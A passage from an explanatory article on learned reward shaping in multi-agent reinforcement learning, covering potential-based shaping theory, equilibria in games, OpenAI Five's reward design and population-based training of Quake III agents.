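# Learned reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

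## What is reward shaping, and why learn it?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that scores what happened. Training makes the agent take well-rewarded actions more often. In many tasks, the reward that defines success comes rarely or only at the end, as with the result of a match. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress along the way. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner got pigeons to peck at a spot by feeding them first for turning towards it, then for moving closer, and finally only for touching it with the beak.

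Many designers still choose the extra rewards by hand. Learned reward shaping leaves some or all of that choice to a second learning process, which adjusts the extra rewards according to how well the trained agents do at the real task. When several agents train together, as in video games with teams and opponents, extra rewards become more necessary and harder to choose.

### A ball game in which only a goal pays

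In a football match between two teams of two, a separate agent could control each player. The match would end at the first goal, with +1 for both agents on the scoring team, −1 for both opponents, and no other rewards. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever et al., 2019) describes a game much like this, built in a physics simulator. Each player is a sphere with two arms and a box for a head, and its agent picks a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match lasts up to 45 seconds, so each agent makes at most 900 decisions.

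Each agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the match, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for every step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. How much a distant reward adds to the return depends heavily on the discount factor γ. A goal scored 900 steps after kick-off adds about 0.0001 to the return at kick-off when γ = 0.99, and about 0.4 when γ = 0.999.

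The standard model of such a match is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states (here the positions and speeds of the players and the ball), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that, given the current state and actions, earlier history does not affect what comes next.

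The result depends on all four players' policies, so each player's best policy depends on what the other three do. A best response is a policy that earns a player the highest return when the other three policies are fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response, so none can gain by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can still be poor. If one player never passes and its teammate never runs into space, neither gains by changing alone, because passing and running into space help only when combined. The pair might win more often if both changed.

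### Why a rare reward stalls learning

Untrained football agents act more or less at random, so they seldom score. A match without a goal gives every agent a return of zero, whatever it did, so the agents cannot learn from it which actions were better. In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) met this problem in a simulator of full eleven-a-side football, where an attack must get through the defence and then beat the keeper to score. Against the hardest built-in opponent, the algorithms they tested achieved a positive score only with an added reward for moving the ball upfield, and only after 500 million training steps.

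Such a reward is sparse in two respects, since few courses of action earn it and it comes late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two in a mathematical model. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a large reward only if it finishes close to a target. Let *d* be the distance between the target and the point the untrained agent reaches on average, measured in units of the target's effective width (which includes the agent's own random variation). For large *d*, learning time grows roughly as

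$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By this formula, an agent that starts six widths away needs on the order of a hundred thousand times as long as one that starts three widths away. The formula does not depend on the number of time steps. Late reward had a milder effect, as the agents first learned to reach the target and then straightened their path.

The model is much simpler than a ball game. It has one agent, a target that does not react, and separate parameters for every time step. It also leaves out random error in the updates, which is a large part of why late rewards cause trouble in practice. Vastola and Rajan also found that strong variation in the situations an agent meets can reduce the slowdown from exponential to polynomial. Even so, the result suggests that an extra reward should help most far from the target, where the task reward was practically flat. Near the target, the agents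 learned quickly without help.

Training several agents at once adds difficulties. For each agent in the ball game, the environment includes the other three players, whose policies keep changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the usual practice of treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed. For example, a shooter may learn to take long shots against naive defenders, but those shots stop scoring once the defenders learn to stay back.

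A team reward also doesn't show which agent earned it. When a team scores a goal, the player who scored and a teammate who stood still both receive +1. Working out which action or agent caused a result is called credit assignment, and Liu and colleagues give it as one reason why teammates find a shared reward hard to optimise together. They also mention that if one teammate learns a passable policy first, the other has reason to stop exploring, because its exploration interferes with the first teammate's play.

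### Shaping by hand: OpenAI Five

The best-documented large example of hand-made shaping is OpenAI Five, the system with which the company OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the central building of the other base. A typical game takes about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero. The goal was to win, but Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they trained on a much longer list of rewards, of which these are a selection:

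| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

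The penalty for a kill offsets part of the large reward for the gold and experience it brings. Every reward except the one for winning or losing is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so barracks, which have a higher listed reward than victory, are worth only about 1.3 if they fall after half an hour. The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own to make the rewards zero-sum. They based the scheme loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves optimal policies unchanged under certain conditions, but acknowledged that its guarantees did not apply.

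A separate setting, "team spirit", governed how far teammates shared their rewards. If hero *i* earns a raw reward ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0 it keeps everything, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. Berner and colleagues cared about full sharing in the end, since the team wins or loses together. But early in training full sharing buries each hero's feedback in the effects of what four others did. They therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over the course of the project, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in a second, shorter run called Rerun. A small experiment on early training supported a low start: τ = 0 did best at first, and 0.5 overtook it as the agents improved. That 1.0 would be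 best later on remained a hypothesis.

Team members set the numbers in the table at the start, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes when new versions appeared. They added the lane penalty because all five heroes tended to crowd into one lane (a path between the two bases), which helped in the short term but lost resources elsewhere. They assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving. A later comparison showed little benefit from this.

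Agents in a small-scale run with only the win-or-loss reward still reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. They needed far more experience to get there than agents trained with the full table of rewards, so shaping made learning more efficient in this case. The run also used a much longer planning horizon, an hour of game time instead of three minutes, so the rewards were not the only difference.

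Designers still work this way. Kurach and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones on the way to the opponent's goal. A team that scores from a distance also receives the rewards for the zones it skipped, because the bonus would otherwise discourage long shots. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same zone reward seven years later.

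### What learning can take over

One problem with setting rewards by hand is the time it takes to compare them. Rerun took two months, so comparing ten reward tables by full training, one after another on the same machines, would have taken nearly two years. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. The team-spirit experiment also suggests that the best setting changes as the agents improve, in which case a designer has to guess a schedule of values.

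An algorithm can learn the *weights* on shaping terms that a person has written. Liu and colleagues rewarded their players for speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponent's goal, and used match results to adjust how much each reward counted. This approach requires learning only a few numbers, but it cannot reward anything the designer failed to list.

Learning can also produce the *shaping function* itself, the rule that assigns an extra reward to each situation. The rule may be a neural network or a piece of code, as in *GARDEN* (2026), a method for cooperative teams that builds an executable reward program. A learned function might reward a player for standing where a pass can reach it, even if no one had thought to reward that. However, learning the whole function means searching a far larger space.

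An algorithm can also learn the *division of reward* among agents, which in effect lets it set the schedule for team spirit. Designers often divide the reward by hand. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026), one agent plays the hands in a card game and another shops between rounds. When the first agent wins a round, part of the reward goes to the second, which will spend the winnings.

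All three rest on the same arrangement of two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training: agents play, collect the shaped reward (the task reward plus the shaping reward) and improve their policies. The outer loop scores the resulting policies on the task reward alone and changes the shaping reward to raise that score. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the shaping reward $f_\phi$, the problem is

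$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \text{Train}\,(r_{\text{task}} + f_\phi)$$

Here "Train" is the whole inner loop, $\pi_\phi$ are the policies it produces, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is their expected return on the task reward. Shaping rewards therefore affect this objective only through the trained policies. Following the formula literally would require a complete training run for every φ, so most practical methods adjust φ while the policies are still learning.

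With several agents, the outer score also depends on the opponents. Two copies of the same policy split their matches evenly however good they become, so measuring improvement requires an outside standard of comparison. Such a standard may be hard to find, because which team looks better can depend on the opponent. Among three teams that Liu and colleagues kept for evaluation, A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

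### From intention to behaviour

Four things are easy to confuse. The designer's *intention* is the behaviour the designer wants, such as good football with passing and defending. The *task reward* is a formal stand-in for that intention, such as +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The *shaped reward* is what the agents train on, which in Liu and colleagues' game includes the reward for speed towards the ball. The *behaviour* is what the trained agents do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the objective of a task, the reward function used in training and the score of the trained policy. Game theorists call the problem of getting behaviour to match intention mechanism design. They write payoff rules so that players who each pursue their own payoff behave as the rule-writer wants.

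Each step can go wrong separately. Early in training, Liu and colleagues' players ran at the ball as fast as they could and crowded around it. This behavior suited the shaped reward but was poor football, and it faded as training went on. The shaped reward can also fail to reflect an improvement in the task. A member of the OpenAI team found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original. The shaped reward had hardly changed, which the team believes is why training had never found the improvement.

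A mismatch between intention and task reward is harder to catch. Kurach and colleagues at first let their agents choose which player to control in defence. The agents tended to use this option to hand players back to the simulator's built-in program, which the scoring rule did not forbid, and the researchers removed the option. *ROOT* (2026), a method for designing robot rewards, uses the term "behavioral gap" for the distance between what a user intended and what a policy with high returns does. An outer loop measures success by the task reward, so it can correct a shaping reward that leads away from the task reward but cannot detect that the task reward itself is wrong.

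## When does shaping leave the solution of a game unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back, so it could keep earning reward without reaching the goal.

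A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published potential-based shaping, a form of shaping that makes such loops worthless. They proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof still works with several agents, but it guarantees less.

### A reward for the change in a score

The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. On each step from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, the agent receives the shaping reward

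$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor that the agent uses in its own return. (The capital Φ is a score for states and has nothing to do with φ, the adjustable numbers of the outer loop.) For the bicycle, the score could rise as the distance to the goal falls. Riding towards the goal would then earn a reward, and riding away would cost about as much.

Lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example without discounting. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions, moving from the first position to the second gives a reward of 2, and moving back gives −1. Each round trip then gives a net reward of 1, so the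 agent does best by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal.

If we replace the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 0 for the goal, a move forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back subtracts 3, and the last move subtracts the 9 the agent has accumulated. (Klassen sets the goal's potential to 9 instead, which adds 9 to every total below.)

| Route from the first position | Task reward alone | With the flat bonus | With potentials |
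|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One round trip first | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten round trips first | 77 | 116 | 77 |

The proof for the general case adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of *T* steps, each with its discount:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\dots \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

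Each score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. If the task never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. If the task has an end, the designer can set the final score to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

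With discounting, individual shaping rewards can seem to favour a policy even when their sum does not. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9. An agent that waits there receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, which looks like a reward for waiting. Over an endless wait, the discounted rewards add up to 10, but every other policy that starts in that state collects the same total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

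The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. The ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return that the agent can get from there. With this potential, the agent can choose the best action by looking only at the reward for the next step. Finding those returns requires solving the task, so designers estimate them. For a grid where a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

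### Equilibria survive too

With several agents, the natural thing to preserve is the set of Nash equilibria, in which every policy is a best response to the others, because there is usually no single best policy. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, agent *i* faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the telescoping sum applies. Shaping therefore changes the return of each of agent *i*'s policies by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), and its best responses stay the same. This is true of every agent, so the set of equilibria stays the same too.

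Two papers proved this result independently in 2011: *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko) and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi). The result holds however many of the agents receive shaping, and in the version by Lu and colleagues each agent can have its own potential. In the two-a-side ball game, for instance, a designer could give one team a potential based on the ball's position and the other team no shaping. The two teams' shaped rewards would no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria would be those of the original game.

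Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, following Ng, Harada and Russell. If a shaping reward that depends on the current and next state is not potential-based, there is a game in which it changes the equilibrium. A flat bonus of 3 per step illustrates their construction. Suppose a single player can go from A to C directly or through B, without discounting. The direct route collects 3 in bonuses and the detour collects 6. If the task reward is 1.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the player should go directly, but adding the bonuses brings the totals to 4.5 for the direct route and 6 for the detour.

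The converse is about shaping that must be safe in *every* environment. Other changes may be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Checking whether a change is one of these requires knowing how the environment behaves, which a learning agent usually doesn't. Other guarantees restrict the reward differently. For example, *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) preserves equilibria in deterministic environments if the learned reward ranks whole trajectories in the same order as the task reward.

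### The same equilibria, but a different result

Most games have more than one equilibrium, and the theorem does not say which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed how much this matters in a small coordination game. Agent 1 moves first and chooses between a safe branch, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch both agents choose action *a* or *b* at the same time, with these rewards:

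| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays *a*** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays *b*** | −10 | 10 |

The game has three equilibria: the safe branch, matching on *a* and matching on *b*. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better by taking the safe branch for a reward of 9. Early in training, the agents choose more or less at random, and the average reward on the risky branch is 0, so agent 1 may well settle for the safe branch before the two learn to match.

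Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of four conditions. A helpful potential assigned 5 to the start, 10 to the risky branch and 15 to a match. A misleading potential assigned the 15 to a mismatch instead. In the fourth condition, the agents received a bonus for entering a state, including 30 for a mismatch, that was never subtracted later.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
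|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of cases |
| Helpful potential | To match in 100% of cases |
| Misleading potential | To take the safe branch; they never settled on matching |
| Plain bonus for a mismatch | To mismatch |

The plain bonus made a mismatch worth 20, twice as much as a match, and so created an equilibrium that the original game did not have. The misleading potential could not create a new equilibrium, but it could still steer agents to a worse equilibrium instead of the best one. It did so after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents needed 29,000 to settle. With the helpful potential, agents were already more likely to match after 2,000 episodes than unshaped agents ever became.

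An older result helps to explain why potentials have this power. Q-learning, the algorithm used here, keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learner with a fixed potential behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates are the potentials, as long as it picks actions by comparing their estimated returns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents. A single agent that keeps exploring will eventually correct bad initial estimates, so they only slow its learning. In a game, the other agents adapt to its early behavior, and by the time it could correct the estimates, their adaptation may have made its poor policy a best response.

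For a designer, the guarantee is considerably weaker in a game than in a single-agent task. It excludes behaviour that was never an equilibrium, but agents can still settle into a bad equilibrium of the original game, like the footballers from the previous section, one of whom never passes while the other never runs into space. A good potential can also improve the final result as well as the speed of learning, whereas a single agent that would have found the optimal policy anyway can only learn faster. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, also from 2011, tested this kind of guidance in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. Its three shaping schemes encouraged habits such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates and taking on specific roles, and shaping could reduce the time the agents needed to learn.

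### Scores that change during training

All of this assumes fixed scores. In learned shaping the outer loop revises the shaping reward while the agents train, and some researchers had thought that the agents could not settle until the potentials did. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The potential may change at any time, provided that the agent uses the score each state had when it arrived there:

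$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here *t* is the time at which the agent reached *s*, and *t′* the time at which it reached *s′*. Suppose a state had a score of 3 when the agent arrived, and the outer loop then raises it to 8. When the agent leaves, the shaping term must subtract 3, the score on arrival, so that the sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). Subtracting 8 instead would give the agent a net loss of 5 unrelated to the task, and the scores would no longer cancel.

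The tests were deliberately harsh. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, every state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered it. In a second version, the potentials tended to be higher far from the goal. Agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route even though the potentials never converged, but they learned it more slowly than agents without shaping. Shaping can therefore leave the solution unchanged without being useful, since these random potentials only slowed learning.

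In the coordination game, with the safe reward lowered to 5, unshaped agents learned to match in fewer than 10% of cases. (Devlin and Kudenko used different learning settings than in 2011, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier 72%.) Agents with random scores matched more often, even when the scores favoured a mismatch, and never settled on mismatching. The random rewards carried no useful knowledge about the game, but they changed how the agents explored, which happened to help in this game.

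Initial Q-values can't replace changing potentials, because nobody knows the later changes when training starts. Changing potentials can therefore keep influencing exploration throughout training. They also suggest a cautious design for learned shaping, in which the outer loop learns the potentials and the shaping formula turns them into rewards. Such a reward is less flexible, because it can only express how good a situation is and cannot directly favour one action over another.

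It is less clear whether the proof applies when the potential depends on the learner itself. Devlin and Kudenko's algebra holds whatever causes the potential to change, but Bahrpeyma reads the theorem more narrowly. On this reading, if the potential depends only on time, the guarantee covers the original task with a clock added to the state. If it depends on the agent's current policy, value estimates or stored data, the guarantee covers a much larger process whose state includes all of those, which does not guarantee that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. An outer loop that responds to the trained policies falls into the second case.

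### Adding credit for each agent's contribution

A potential doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem of a shared reward, which pays an idle teammate as much for a goal as the scorer. A *difference reward* deals with this directly. Each agent receives the team's result minus the result that the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here *G* is the team's result, *z* is the actions of all the agents, and *z₋ᵢ* is *z* with agent *i*'s action removed or replaced by a default. If the goal would have gone in without the idle teammate but not without the scorer, the idle teammate receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the scorer receives 1 − 0 = 1.

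In a single-round game, the subtracted term does not depend on agent *i*'s action. It shifts the reward for each of the agent's actions by the same amount, so the agent's best responses are the same as with the full team reward. This is less certain over many steps, because an agent's earlier actions affect the later situations in which the comparison applies. The designer also needs a way to work out what would have happened without the agent.

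*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines potential-based shaping with difference rewards in two ways. The first uses the result without the agent, *G(z₋ᵢ)*, as the potential. This keeps the guarantee about equilibria, and the designer does not have to invent a potential. The second, called DRiP, starts from difference rewards and adds a potential based on knowledge of the task. In the best cases, which relied on good prior knowledge, agents using DRiP learned 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone, or reached joint policies 196% better. However, DRiP's potential only preserves the equilibria of the game *with difference rewards*, which may differ from those of the original game.

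### The attempt to make any advice safe

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to score a state. For example, a coach might want to reward a player for passing when an opponent closes in, which a potential over states alone cannot express. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs, Φ(*s*, *a*). The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action, so an agent that maximises the shaped return would favour first actions with low potentials. To cancel this bias, the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions.

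Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, claimed that the guarantee holds for any advice. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, takes an arbitrary reward function from an adviser and learns a second value function alongside the agent's own. This second function estimates the return from the *negative* of the advice and serves as a changing potential over states and actions. Once it is learned, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average. The potentials start at zero, so the leftover term −Φ(s₀, a₀) seemed to vanish.

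The leftover term is zero only at the start of training. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, after which the episode ends. Action *a* has a task reward of 1 and action *b* a task reward of 0, but the adviser wrongly recommends *b* with a reward of 2. The second value function learns a potential of −2 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The shaping reward for *b* is then 0 − (−2) = 2, so the agent learns a value of 2 for *b* and 1 for *a*, and prefers *b*. By this time the leftover term is 2 for *b* and 0 for *a* in every new episode.

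More generally, if the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice, the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice. No method can do that for arbitrary advice and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action fixes the example, since *b* is then worth 2 − 2 = 0, but it also removes the advice that the method was meant to include.

Behboudian and colleagues pointed out the error in 2020 and proposed a replacement in which the advice directly influences the choice of actions and fades over time. Bahrpeyma lists their 2022 version among the methods that recover the original solution in the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than leaving it unchanged throughout. The guarantee would be weaker still in a game, because the advice may already have determined which equilibrium the agents reach by the time it fades.

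### What breaks the guarantee in practice

Even correct potentials can fail if the program mishandles the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and in practice γ is nearly always far above that. The problem comes from the term γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state, because the agent's actions influence where the episode ends.

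The same mistake can create a new equilibrium. If training in the coordination game stops after the second move, and a mismatch has a potential of 30 while every other state has 0, then without discounting a mismatch is worth −10 + 30 = 20 and a match is still worth 10. The plain bonus that Devlin and Kudenko tried had much the same effect.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode. In the ball game, a team with the ball near the opponents' goal when the 45 seconds end would have to give back everything it had earned for getting there. The zone reward that Kurach and colleagues used for eleven-a-side football lacks this step. A team can't collect it by going in circles, because each zone counts only once, but it keeps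 the reward even if it never scores. A learned potential won't be zero at the end of an episode by itself, so the programmer has to set it to zero.

The cancellation can also fail in the many algorithms that save past steps in a replay buffer and train on them again later. Suppose that, without discounting, a step went from a state with a score of 3 to one with a score of 5, which gave a shaping reward of 2. Later the outer loop raises the two scores to 13 and 15. If the program keeps the old score for the first state but looks up the new one for the second, it computes 15 − 3 = 12, and the cancellation fails. If it recomputes both, it gets 15 − 13 = 2, which is ordinary potential-based shaping with the current scores. Bahrpeyma warns that even with recomputed scores, each revision gives the learner a new problem to solve, and that the theorems don't cover how well it copes with the sequence.

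The theorems also compare policies by their exact returns, whereas deep reinforcement learning only approximates returns with neural networks. The equivalence between potentials and initial value estimates is a result about tables. It need not hold for a network, where changing the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved the effectiveness of shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised theory it should make no difference.

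## How does a population of agents evolve its own rewards?

Selection is one way to run the outer loop. A group of agents trains together, each with its own shaping reward. Periodically, losing agents copy the policies and rewards of winning agents and change the copied rewards slightly at random. Rewards that help agents win spread through the group, and the others disappear. The method needs only match results, so nobody has to work out how a change in the reward would alter the trained policy.

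Researchers evolved rewards long before deep reinforcement learning. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of creatures that learned during their lives from an inborn sense of which situations were good, and that sense evolved over the generations. In 2008 Stefan Elfwing and colleagues evolved potential-based shaping rewards, together with settings such as the learning rate, for a simulated car and a foraging robot. In such work, offspring usually inherit a reward but must relearn the task from scratch. This is practical for small problems, but an agent in a 3D game may need billions of steps to learn.

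### Training and selection at the same time

Population-based training (PBT) avoids the fresh starts by letting agents inherit what others have learned. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the size of each update. Engineers usually tune these either by training many networks side by side and keeping the best, which spends most of the computing on poor settings, or by training one network after another, which takes a long time. PBT begins like the side-by-side search, but the networks exchange results along the way. Each member of the population repeats four steps:

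1. It trains for a while with its current settings.
2. It measures its performance on the score that matters.
3. Once it has trained long enough since its last change, it compares itself with the rest of the population. If another member does clearly better, it copies that member's network and settings.
4. After copying, it changes the settings slightly at random and goes back to training.

The method suits reward learning because the score in the second step can differ from the one the network trains on, and can be as crude as a count of wins. The weights on the shaping terms are treated like any other settings. The policies train on the shaped reward, and the task reward determines which agents the others copy.

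Jaderberg and colleagues use a small example to show why it helps to change settings during training. Two numbers, *x* and *y*, both start at 0.9, and the goal is to raise the score 1.2 − *x*² − *y*². Training can only follow the slope of a substitute score, 1.2 − *ax*² − *by*², where *a* and *b* are settings. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, training brings *x* to zero but leaves *y* unchanged, so the true score rises from −0.42 to 0.39 and stops there. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, only *y* goes to zero, and the true score again stops at 0.39. Switching from one setting to the other partway through a run would bring both numbers to zero and the true score to its maximum of 1.2.

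A designer who fixes the shaping weights in advance can use only one of the two settings. OpenAI changed the team spirit parameter by hand during training for a similar reason. With PBT, the network that performs best at the end has trained under a series of settings, its own and those of the agents it copied, so the method produces a schedule without anyone planning one.

### Capture the Flag: a weight for each of 13 events

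The best-known use of PBT to learn rewards is For The Win (FTW), an agent that DeepMind researchers trained to play a version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games*). Each of the two teams has two players and a flag to guard. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base, provided that its own team's flag is safe there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player sees only a small image from its own point of view, and the map layout changes from game to game.

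The task reward is the result of the match, which comes after 4,500 decisions. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a win adds only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the return at the start of the match. An agent that trained against copies of itself with this reward alone learned nothing.

The game also gives points for events such as picking up a flag. The FTW agents turned these events into rewards with a look-up table that holds one number for each of 13 events. The table below gives the sign the designers chose for each number and the points the original game awards. Some of the comparison agents used those points as a fixed shaping reward.

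| Event | Sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return our flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns our flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| I tag an opponent who does not | + | 1 |
| An opponent tags me while I have the flag | − | 0 |
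| An opponent tags me while I do not | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Each agent began with random reward sizes for the 13 events, between 0.1 and 10, drawn so that a value below 1 was as likely as one above it. Winning the match was not one of these events, so the task reward never entered the agents' training directly. It affected training only by determining which agents were copied.

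Jaderberg and colleagues write the two loops as two objectives. For an agent *p* with policy $\pi_p$ and look-up table $w_p$, the inner objective is the expected return on its own rewards:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid w_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event that the agent registers at step *t*, if any, and $w_p$ turns it into a reward. The outer objective is the probability of winning with the policy that this training produces:

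$$J_{\text{outer}}(w_p, h_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,P(\text{the team of } \pi_p^{w,h} \text{ wins})\,\right]$$

The other settings, $h_p$, which include the learning rate, evolve along with the rewards. Both averages are over random maps and over teammates and opponents from the population. The table $w_p$ replaces φ in the general formula for learned shaping.

The population had 30 agents. For each training game, the program picked one agent at random and then three more, favoring agents of similar strength. An agent that the first would beat half the time was about seven times as likely to be picked as one it would beat five times out of six. The result of a match between unequal players is predictable, so it gives little information about which rewards work.

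### One round of copying

To compare agents, the program gave each one an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. The gap between two ratings predicts who will win. For copying, the program compared a team of two copies of agent A with a team of two copies of agent B, which doubles the gap:

$$P(\text{B's team wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-2(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

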